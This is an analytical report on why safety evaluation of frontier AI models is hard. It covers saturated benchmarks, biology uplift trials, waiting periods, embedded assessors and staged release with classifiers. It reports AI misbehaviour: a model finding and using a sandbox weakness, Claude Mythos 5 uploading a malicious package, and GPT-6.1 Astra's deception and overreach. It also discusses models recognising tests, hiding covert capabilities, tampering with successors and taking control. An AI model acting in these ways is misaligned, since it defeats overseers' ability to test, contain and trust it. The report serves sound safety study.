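The opposite failure occurs when a test detects the capability and then immediately stops being useful. Cybench is a public collection of 40 hacking puzzles from four competitions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company released only to selected partners, gives results for 35 of them. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 89% on a single attempt, Sonnet 4.6 solved 96%, and Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both solved 100%. Anthropic concluded that Cybench was no longer informative enough about what its best models could do.

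A perfect score shows that a model has at least the skill the puzzles demand. It sets no upper limit, so it cannot support an inability argument about anything harder. The shared score also hid the fact that Mythos Preview was much better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at developing exploits, the programs that attackers use to take advantage of software flaws. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that people had underrated Mythos Preview partly because both models scored close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks first used to compare them. Some early comparisons had also used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos Preview.

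Most of Anthropic's general tests of how well models work alone had also saturated by February 2026, when it argued that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. It therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. Employees who use a model every day know a lot about its weaknesses, but 16 is a small sample, and people with an interest in the company are not impartial.

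In June, METR (2026) gave another model, Mythos 5, 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find the model's limits quickly. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had previously evaluated had solved. It also sometimes misread subtle instructions and, in an open-ended research task, chose poor measures of success. METR could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities and said it would need to develop more hard tasks to do so. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, because the results fitted the existing trend and Anthropic had supplied a little evidence supporting the same conclusion.

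When METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR ran few tests of its own and had ten business days of access for them. Anthropic could also review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. An outside evaluator with no test hard enough to challenge the model has to depend more on the developer, which weakens the reason for having an outside evaluator. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) note this difficulty in the title of their November METR report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which goes on to say that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

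Developers can write harder tests, but each is useful for only a short time. If a test is much too hard, every model scores zero, which shows little about how close the danger is. If it is slightly too easy, the next model may pass it completely. Hard tasks also take skilled people a long time to write and check, while models improve every few months.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The concern about biological weapons is that a model could help an untrained person do the physical work, and exam questions about viruses test only what the model knows. A human trial measures this help directly by giving one group the model and another group only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest and longest such trial in a real laboratory.

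The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI along with the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, the participants worked with a harmless virus on five tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

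The main outcome was the number of people who finished the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people in the AI group did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). AI may have helped with growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059). The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. They combined all the tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the results, and estimated that AI help multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with plausible values from 0.74 to 2.62.

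Far fewer people finished than the researchers had expected. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Someone who thought there was a 30% chance that the models doubled the odds should still put that chance at about 22% after this result. By the usual formula, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a doubling would need more than 300 people in each group.

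The trial measured how well beginners could elicit help from the models, which is realistic for one kind of threat. Participants often struggled to get correct DNA sequences and reagents from the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. More practised users, or users with tools built around the model, might have gained more, so Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

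The trial was also too slow to keep up with model releases. It began on 26 June 2025 with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 became available to the participants on 7 August, with about two weeks left. By the time the paper appeared on 18 February 2026, Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 and OpenAI had released GPT-5.2. This resembles the loan program whose supplier replaces it before the results arrive. A developer could run a trial on each new model before release, but an eight-week trial would take up much of the interval between models even if the analysis were instant.

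Studies done on a computer are easier to repeat. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) recruited ten people without a scientific or technical background for written questions and 47 people with such a background for programming tasks, and covered eight sets of biology tests. Such studies include the human user without needing a laboratory, but they leave out the manual work that most of the people in Boston failed at. Step-by-step measurements like those of Hong and colleagues seem the most promising compromise, because they produce useful data even when hardly anyone finishes.

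### Treating the capability as present

Companies that released models with extra safeguards in 2025 treated a dangerous capability they could not rule out as if it were present. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May, it had not determined that the model had crossed its threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons, but it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for every earlier model. It therefore applied the safeguards its policy required for models beyond the threshold, including classifiers that block dangerous exchanges in real time and tighter security against theft of the model. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

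Suppose safeguards cost $20 million and would prevent an average of $800 million in harm if the model has the capability. They are then worth installing whenever the chance that it does exceeds 2.5%. In the earlier example, that chance is still 4% after a negative result on the test that catches 90% of capable models, so the developer should install the safeguards whatever the result. A better test would be worth paying for only if a negative result could bring the chance below 2.5%.

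The change of default also gives developers a question they can answer. Nobody can verify that a test would detect an ability that no model has shown, but testers can send a filter thousands of dangerous requests today and count how many get through. The filter still has to work in the actual product. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier. As a result, Anthropic raised its past estimate of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low". During those eleven months, the precaution was weaker than the company believed, so any decision that relied on it was less safe than it looked.

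Evidence that a precaution was justified may come much later. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints an October 2026 reply in which Amodei defends Anthropic's strict biological filters, citing "concerning results in bio uplift trials" and potential attempts at misuse that the company had blocked. The trial in Boston used older models, so its weak result does not contradict this. But outsiders cannot judge the size of the effect from a single phrase in a public argument.

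This kind of precaution suits a model that runs on the developer's own computers. OpenAI could not attach a lasting filter to gpt-oss, because anyone who downloaded the model could remove it, so the company put a lot of effort into showing that the model lacked the capability. Some dangers also have no obvious filter. A developer can block questions about pathogens with modest inconvenience to legitimate biologists, but when a model might speed up AI research too much, the danger comes from the same work the company wants the model to do.

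### Why inability arguments expire

An inability argument, which holds that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous capability, applies only to a particular model used with particular tools. The next model may have that capability, in which case the argument no longer applies. However, a good filter or a reliable method of training a model to behave well might be at least partly reusable for the next model.

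METR's reviews of Anthropic over a year show how much can depend on the argument that a model's capabilities are limited. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of contributing to a catastrophe through their own actions. METR already relied partly on Opus 4's limited capabilities. A year later the models were far more capable, and Anthropic had raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

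In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed that estimate for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the safeguards and to the training meant to make the models behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

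The review was fairly light. It was based only on the internal version of Anthropic's report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. METR says the company asked for no redactions and that the conclusions did not change. If anything, these conditions make the criticism more credible, because Anthropic had a chance to soften it.

The inability argument was also becoming out of date before the review was public. Anthropic's report covered its models as of 15 July and came out in mid-August. The review followed on 20 October, after Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1. An argument that the July models were too weak to do great harm gives no assurance about a stronger one in September unless someone repeats the work.

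The first claim in Anthropic's argument is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities they could use without being noticed. In its list of limitations, the company concedes that these capabilities might be stronger than it believes, and that more models may recognise when they are being tested. A model that could hide its actions well might also hide that ability from the test for it. The regress therefore returns in a worse form, because the ability being tested for would itself lower the catch rate.

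If limited capability is the main reason to believe that a model is safe, the developer should state in the safety case when that reason will no longer hold. The developer could set an expiry date, or require a new argument whenever a model scores higher than its predecessor by a stated amount on a test that has not saturated. The date would have to move closer when progress speeds up, because a margin that covers six months of progress at the old rate covers only three if the rate doubles.

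### What the tests can still do

The regress affects only negative results. If a model breaks into a realistic practice network, the developer knows it can do so, even if the test often misses dangerous models. A test that finds only one dangerous model in five can't show that the others are safe, but it would still let the developer keep that one from being released without safeguards. Running such a test usually costs very little compared with training a model.

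Testers also only need to find what the people they worry about could get out of a model before the developer can respond, not everything it could ever do. If a team of experts with good tools spends weeks trying to get help with a weapon and fails, an amateur with a chat window will probably fail too, so a negative result after serious elicitation deserves more weight than one from a quick quiz. This reasoning is weaker against a government laboratory or thousands of people sharing tricks, and weaker still for a model that anyone can download.

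The lack of a positive control is temporary for any one capability. Once a model clearly has the capability, testers can run the old tests on it and see which ones would have detected the capability. They can also take away the model's tools, give it less time or use worse prompts, and measure how quickly the tests start to miss the capability. Testers could use Mythos Preview this way to check hacking tests, including tests of open models that later approach its level. This method comes too late to help with the first capable model, for which precaution is the better protection. It also requires the company that owns that model to let other testers use it.

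## Safety tests that must be harmless, and models used before they are approved

A developer who knows what a model can do must still find out what it would do given the chance. Suppose a bank wants to know whether an AI agent would steal if it ran the bank's payments. A responsible tester tries the agent in a mock bank with invented customers and worthless balances. The agent can't steal real money there, so a clean record shows only how it behaves when theft is impossible. To see how it behaves when theft is possible, the bank would have to give it the real accounts.

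Banks have the same problem with new employees, and they manage it by starting people on small sums, insuring against losses and calling the police when money disappears. These remedies work because the bank survives the first theft. The circular requirement is much harder to escape if the first failure would leave nobody able to respond.

### The first critical try

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this possibility in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024). He ties the idea to the first moment at which AI systems could take control from humanity if they tried. Before then, people can survive a model's misbehaviour, study it and correct it, but from then on they depend on the systems choosing not to try.

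Carlsmith distinguishes several ways of reaching that point. One system might be able to take over alone, or several might be able to by working together. Many systems might also each grab some power without coordination, over a short or long period, until people had lost control. He thinks the world could plausibly prevent any single system from ever being able to take over alone, and should try to. The other cases look harder to avoid if companies put superhuman agents to work throughout the economy.

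Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are much more pessimistic in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that engineers can test their methods only on systems too weak to kill everyone, and that the methods must then work on a stronger system, with no chance to correct a failure. They compare this to space probes, which engineers can test at length on the ground but cannot reach for repairs after launch.

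A model that deceives its testers could pass every test and still fail at the critical moment. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 20% chance that a model would abuse real power. She runs 100 tests, and such a model has a 2% chance of misbehaving in each one. If the model behaves well in all 100, the chance that it would abuse real power falls to about 3%. But this assumes that each test has an independent chance of fooling the model. If such a model can reliably tell that it holds no real power, it will behave well every time, and the chance stays at 20%. The evaluation awareness described earlier shows that current tests give models plenty of clues.

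A model could also fail without deceiving anyone, because real power brings options it never had in training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with how people evolved a liking for sugar and fat, which helped their ancestors survive, and later used modern technology to invent ice cream and artificial sweeteners. More convincing tests do little about this kind of failure, since a harmless test cannot offer the dangerous options.

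The circularity is strict only for direct evidence of how a model behaves when it could really take over. Plenty of indirect evidence is available earlier, and the dispute is about how informative it is.

### What the replies assume

Developers can learn a lot by studying the real failures of models that are too weak to do lasting damage, and some of these models already misbehave outside the laboratory. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) mentions the Hugging Face breach and a case in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library of Python software.

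A plan on Anthropic's alignment science blog makes this kind of learning systematic. Researchers look for signs of misalignment using several methods, including inspecting the model's internals. If they find any, they try to identify the cause, rewind the later stages of training as far as necessary and try again. They stop when the model appears well aligned, or change plans if they keep failing in the same way.

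The plan assumes that faults are visible and that retraining removes the fault as well as its visible signs. Suppose each training attempt produces a sound model 50% of the time, a visibly bad one 40% of the time, and a bad one that looks sound 10% of the time. If the researchers discard every visibly bad model, the one they keep has a one in six chance of being bad. That is much better than the one in two chance they started with, but only better checks can lower it further, however many times they retrain. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says it is hard to tell whether companies' training has just taught models to game the alignment benchmarks.

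Another reply is to increase a model's power gradually. The bank could let its agent handle $100, then $1,000, then $10,000, and stop at the first theft. This assumes that a dishonest agent would steal the small sums. An agent that wanted a large sum would have good reason to wait, so its clean record would be no evidence of how it would behave at the next step. Gradually expanding a fleet of self-driving cars avoids this problem because the cars don't drive well in order to get the fleet expanded. The method also requires steps small enough to learn from and someone who can still take the power back. Carlsmith's hope of keeping each system below the critical level also assumes that the systems don't combine.

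By inspecting a model's internal activity, researchers might find a plan to deceive without having to tempt the model or wait for it to act. But they would need to recognise such a plan, and they can practise only on models that they have trained to deceive or happened to catch deceiving. As with planted capabilities, the artificial cases may be easier to find than the real ones. Inspection also helps less with a model that sincerely means well but would change once it had new options, because it does not yet have a plan to find.

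The three replies are stronger together, because a deceptive model would have to pass up small gains for a long time while hiding its reasons from people looking inside it. But all three rely on some continuity between the model in the test and the model with real power, and nobody has measured how much there is. Cotra says there are no settled methods even for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore right that clean test results cannot give high confidence that a system capable of taking over is safe. But their prediction of near-certain disaster also requires that present training methods almost always produce dangerous aims, which is just as hard to establish without good measurements.

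### Isolation and realism

Testers face a smaller version of the problem whenever they build a technical sandbox. An agent repairing a program would normally download other people's code, read documentation online and ask a colleague what the program is for. If the sandbox prevents this, the agent may fail at tasks it could do in real use, and may work out that it is being tested.

Testers can restore some realism. Besides simulating the agent's tools, as OpenAI did, they can give it copies of websites or plant fake passwords that trigger an alarm when used. They can also connect it to the real internet and have a person approve each outgoing message. Access to live systems could let the agent escape the test environment. The copied websites and the approval step may also reveal to the agent that it is being tested.

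Isolation that contained one model may not contain the next. OpenAI's report on long-horizon work describes a long-running model that spent an hour searching for a weakness in a sandbox meant to block outside access and found one, where earlier models had given up.

The risk that a model escapes during a safety test depends heavily on how persistent it is. To rule out misbehaviour in more than one run in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 clean runs. A model that misbehaves at exactly that rate would do so about three times on average in 30,000 runs. If the sandbox stops 99 out of 100 escape attempts and the model makes one attempt each time it misbehaves, it has about a 3% chance of escaping during the whole test. If it makes 100 independent attempts each time, it has a 63% chance of escaping each time it misbehaves.

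Better models therefore make the trade-off worse, because they notice false surroundings more quickly and are more likely to escape real ones. Testers can respond by matching the setting to the danger. A test of whether a model can write self-spreading malicious software should run on machines with no outside connection, even if the model realises it is being tested, because the test mainly measures ability. A test of how honestly a model reports its own mistakes needs a lifelike setting but hardly any dangerous tools.

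### When a test stops a release

Harmless tests can still keep a bad model from the public. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks.

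As with capability tests, a bad result is informative even if the tests miss many bad models. The case also shows that a company may act on such a result even when no law requires it to.

This case is weak evidence of the share of bad models that OpenAI's tests catch, because a model that hid the same faults better might have passed. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much harm GPT-6.1 Astra would have done. The commercial cost of withholding it was probably modest, since OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra in September and had GPT-6.2 Astra ready in November. A company that had fallen a year behind its rivals would find the same decision much harder.

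The decision also came after OpenAI had trained the model and run it for testing. Withholding a model from customers does not by itself determine what the company's own staff may do with it.

### Waiting before internal use

A model can do harm long before its release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that internal use may create unacceptable risks of misuse or misalignment, and that even storing a powerful model is dangerous because someone could steal it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that a misaligned model might tamper with its successor, or run copies of itself inside the company without permission. According to Apollo, tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development.

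Delaying only the public release leaves these risks in place. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, warns developers against delaying public release unless they also delay development and internal deployment. One of its examples is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had by then kept from the public for four months.

A rule against any internal use of a model before someone has shown it to be safe would be strictly circular, because testing a model requires using it. Proposals for a minimum waiting period avoid this by allowing some uses at once and postponing others. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) would allow only safety testing during the wait. Amodei proposes a narrower legal rule against using a much more capable new model to improve future ones, and Anthropic is trying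 a short version of it. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, wants the wait to begin only when the public gets the model.

| Proposal | Length | What the developer may not do meanwhile | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| annawang | 10 days, possibly rising to 90 | Use the model internally for anything except safety testing | When an auditor receives the model's fingerprint |
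| Amodei's proposed law | 60 to 90 days at first | Use the model to make future frontier models more capable | After training |
| Anthropic's experiment | 14 days | Use the model in research aimed at making future models more capable | After training |
| Patel | 90 days | Use the model to build its successor | At public release |

The fingerprint in annawang's proposal is a hash, a short code calculated from the model's exact weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Any change to the weights changes the hash, so the developer cannot test one version and secretly deploy another. The developer files a hash for every checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training.

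The rule covers a model family as soon as any of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Models below a fixed level of capability are exempt. A developer who wrongly claims that a model is not covered is penalized. In an emergency, the auditor can release one named checkpoint early, for example to fight a model that is already causing damage. The standards body must then confirm or revoke the decision.

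The developer may keep training a checkpoint while it waits. annawang decided against also blocking this training because developers would then submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and better training methods would accumulate during the pause and produce a larger jump afterwards.

Applied literally, the rule discourages late repairs. If testers find a fault on day nine of a ten-day wait, the repaired model has a new hash and must start the wait again. Restarting is statistically sound because a repair can introduce new faults, but a developer in a hurry may be tempted to call the fault minor. One option, which annawang mentions, is to count the wait from any sufficiently similar checkpoint. This would reduce the temptation, but someone would have to judge what counts as similar.

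A waiting period avoids the circular requirement because any developer can wait, whereas perhaps no developer can prove that a model is safe. The drawback is that a dangerous model will be approved when the wait ends unless someone has found a reason to stop it and has the power to do so. The wait also provides no evidence from ordinary work. OpenAI's experience with its long-running model suggests that some failures appear only when staff use a model for their own tasks, which annawang's proposal would not allow until the wait is over.

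Ten or fourteen days is also short for a thorough examination. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risk evaluations. It also notes that METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its release in 2025. annawang expects problems involving long tasks, memory or large groups of agents to take even longer to appear.

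Patel argues that a model too dangerous for the public is even more dangerous as the builder of its successor. He says that before trusting a model to build its successor, a company must solve every problem it would have to solve for public release. This is doubtful, because a public model has to be safe with millions of strangers, some of them looking for help with a weapon, whereas a company knows its researchers and can watch them. Even so, his proposal would give outsiders 90 days to find faults that a company's own testers had missed, and would stop a company from withholding its best models from the public while using them to speed up its own research.

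Patel's rule could create a new loop if a government combined it with certain other rules. If the public release of a model required a record of its use in AI research, and that use required public release, no model could qualify. On its own, his rule avoids this because it restricts only work on a successor, so staff could still test the model and use it for other things.

### How much time the delays buy

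Anthropic's experiment delays only some internal uses of a new model. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the promise, which covers "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" for the first 14 days after training. Staff can presumably use the model for safety research or office work from the first day. The company will have to decide what counts as safety research, since a better way of training a model to follow instructions may also make it more capable.

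The delay to pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from text, holds back a model that does not exist yet, so the company cannot base the decision on tests of that model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation that Anthropic wanted better security for its model weights and better alignment before training the next generation, so it postponed that training from November to January. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay, and calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

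Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the next run can start with better methods than it would have had in November.

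The same group estimates that a 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic applied it to every new model. It would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, get similar results for superintelligence. They estimate that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The total delay is longer than a single wait because every new model has to wait, but it is still only a few months because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. They used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so the agreement between the two sets of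 figures is not independent confirmation. They also point out that Amodei had earlier spoken of gaining "an extra year or two".

Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says that Amodei is offering to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to about 85. The comparison is fair for the speed of progress, but a delay can be useful even when dangerous capabilities arrive only slightly later. If Anthropic's security engineers get six more weeks to protect the next model before anyone can steal it, that model will be safer even if its abilities arrive only three days late. An outsider would need to know what the engineers finished in those six weeks, which the forecasts do not cover.

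A developer could also restrict the models it uses for research by age or capability. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) describes a lag, which would allow AI research only with models at least a set number of months old, and a freeze, which would rule out models above a chosen level of capability. elifland and romeo slightly prefer a cap on the share of computing power that a company spends on making models more capable. The cap would slow progress immediately, while a lag would have more effect in the long run, so they would ideally combine the two. A cap doesn't require anyone to judge whether a particular model is safe, but someone has to check the company's accounts of its computing.

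### Assessors inside the companies

Outsiders who see only finished models cannot verify a waiting period or a rule about internal use. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a team of six METR employees roughly the same access as its own employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has company equipment and a workspace in Anthropic's offices.

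METR will publish its own risk assessments. Anthropic cannot veto them, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), but it can require narrow redactions. The company's other evaluators get less access and have more limited rights to publish, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026).

Even narrow redactions can remove most of the evidence a reader would want to see. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose this removal, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is better than silent editing because readers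 know how much they are taking on trust, but they still cannot check the reasoning for themselves.

OpenAI's arrangement, announced in November, is more limited. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September the company had already included time to fix problems before publication in its principles for outside assessors. A short delay makes sense when a report describes a security flaw that thieves could use. When a report finds that a model is misaligned, a delay could mean that the public learns of the problem only after the company has released the model.

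Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI. The team will look for models that try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment, during training and internal deployment as well as in tests. Apollo insisted on the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

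OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised assessors employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but says the terms do not meet Altman's commitment. The duration matters as much as the access, because a company can train and start using a new model a week after the assessors leave. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed reports at least every quarter and a clear procedure for raising urgent concerns.

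Embedded assessors reduce the circularity around internal use by watching that use as it happens. They can see what a model does in real work, and whether the company's monitoring covers that work, before the public depends on the model. But by then the risky activity has begun, and the companies still decide whether it continues. Anthropic has likened the METR team to the examiners whom supervisors station inside large banks, but those examiners report to an authority that can order the bank to stop, while METR can publish a warning. Amodei wants legislation that would let the government block both commercial releases and internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports that power but expects decisions to be contested because the science of assessing these risks is so immature.

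## Staged access to general-purpose models

Staged access means releasing a model to successively larger or less vetted groups and deciding after each stage whether to continue. Assessors inside a company can see how its staff use the model, but the staff are not trying to break into hospital computer systems with it, so the developer has to give some outsiders access to learn what they will do.

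The practice goes back to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, so it first published only a small version. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, and watched for misuse in between. Anyone could download each version, so the stages differed only in how capable the model was. Developers of the most capable models now usually keep them on computers they control and vary who may use them. This lets developers change the safeguards or end a stage that goes badly.

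### What each group can reveal

| Group | What it can reveal that earlier groups could not | What it still leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Government testers | How the model performs against secret systems and attack methods that companies may not see | How it performs in ordinary organisations |
| Vetted partners | What it does with their own private software, and whether people can act on its results | How people who want to do harm would use it |
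| Verified professionals | Where the safeguards block legitimate work, across many kinds of job | How people who would fail the checks, or avoid them, would behave |
| The public | Real attempts at misuse, and the effects of use on a large scale | Misuse that nobody detects |

Developers don't always give these groups access in order. In 2026, Anthropic offered the public a restricted version of its strongest model four months before it opened its full programme for verified security professionals.

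### The safeguard loop

The need for safeguards on a model that could help attackers creates a circular requirement. A cautious developer will not release the model until its safeguards have withstood real misuse, but real misuse begins only after release. The developer can hire people to attack the safeguards beforehand, but this provides insufficient evidence because the testers are few and stop when their contract ends. Criminals can keep trying for as long as the model is available, and if one of them finds a method that works and shares it, others can use it too.

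Anthropic spent most of 2026 trying to get round this loop with its Mythos models.

### Fifty partners and ten thousand flaws

On 7 April, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that it did not plan to release the model to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a plan to give access instead to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. They would use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems before similar models became common.

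By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use). Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. Outside the project, Epoch AI found that serious vulnerabilities from 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. Those totals include flaws found without Mythos Preview, but the timing fits the partners' accounts.

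Anthropic's own tests had already shown that the model could find flaws, and the partner stage revealed that people could not repair them fast enough. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, many of whom are volunteers, and only 75 had been patched. Most of the reports were recent, and maintainers have 90 days to respond by convention, but some had asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. Companies repairing their own code were much faster, patching more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with the help of Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could use.

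The partner stage also provided evidence of how reliable the model's judgement was. Independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 reported flaws in open-source software that Mythos Preview had rated as serious. About 91% were real, but only 62% were serious.

None of this tested the safeguards that a public release would need. The partners had access so they could look for flaws and work out how attackers might exploit them, and the safeguards would have to block that kind of work for everyone else.

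### A trial on a weaker model

Anthropic tried its new safeguards on a less dangerous model first. On 16 April it released Claude Opus 4.7 with filters that detect and block high-risk requests about cyberattacks. It had also experimented with reducing the model's hacking skills during training. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) quotes the company's hope that "real-world deployment of these safeguards" would help it work towards a broad release of Mythos-class models.

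Testing the filters on a weaker model first avoids part of the circular requirement. Real users and attackers encounter the filters, but an attacker who gets past them reaches only a model that cannot do the worst damage. The trial should also give a good estimate of how often the filters will interrupt honest work on the stronger model, because many of the same programmers will later use it.

Staged access is less informative about determined attackers, because their effort depends on what they can gain. A criminal group has little reason to spend weeks breaking into a model that is not much better than the tools it already has. If the group finds a way past the filters, it may keep quiet and save the method for a stronger model with similar filters.

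### The public release of Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* points out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for such a model.

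On 2 June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations and said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that, to its knowledge, no developer had yet built sufficiently robust safeguards. A week later, it judged its own safeguards robust enough for general release. It had doubled the number of staff working on the problem during the month before the launch, so it may have finished the safeguards in that week. But Anthropic had not published a standard that outsiders could use to check.

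Fable's main safeguard is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect dangerous requests and answers. When one flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is told. The classifiers also check for distillation, in which a rival collects a model's answers in bulk to train its own. Anthropic set them to react to many requests that were probably harmless, and in early data less than 5% of sessions switched to Opus.

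Suppose one session in 10,000 involves a real attempt at misuse, and the classifiers divert 5% of all sessions. Then at least 499 of every 500 diverted sessions will be innocent. Anthropic can tolerate so many false alarms because a diverted user still gets an answer from a good model. A broad filter that blocks nearly all biology questions also needs less evidence than a precise one, because it only has to recognise the subject. A precise filter has to distinguish a vaccine researcher from someone pretending to be one.

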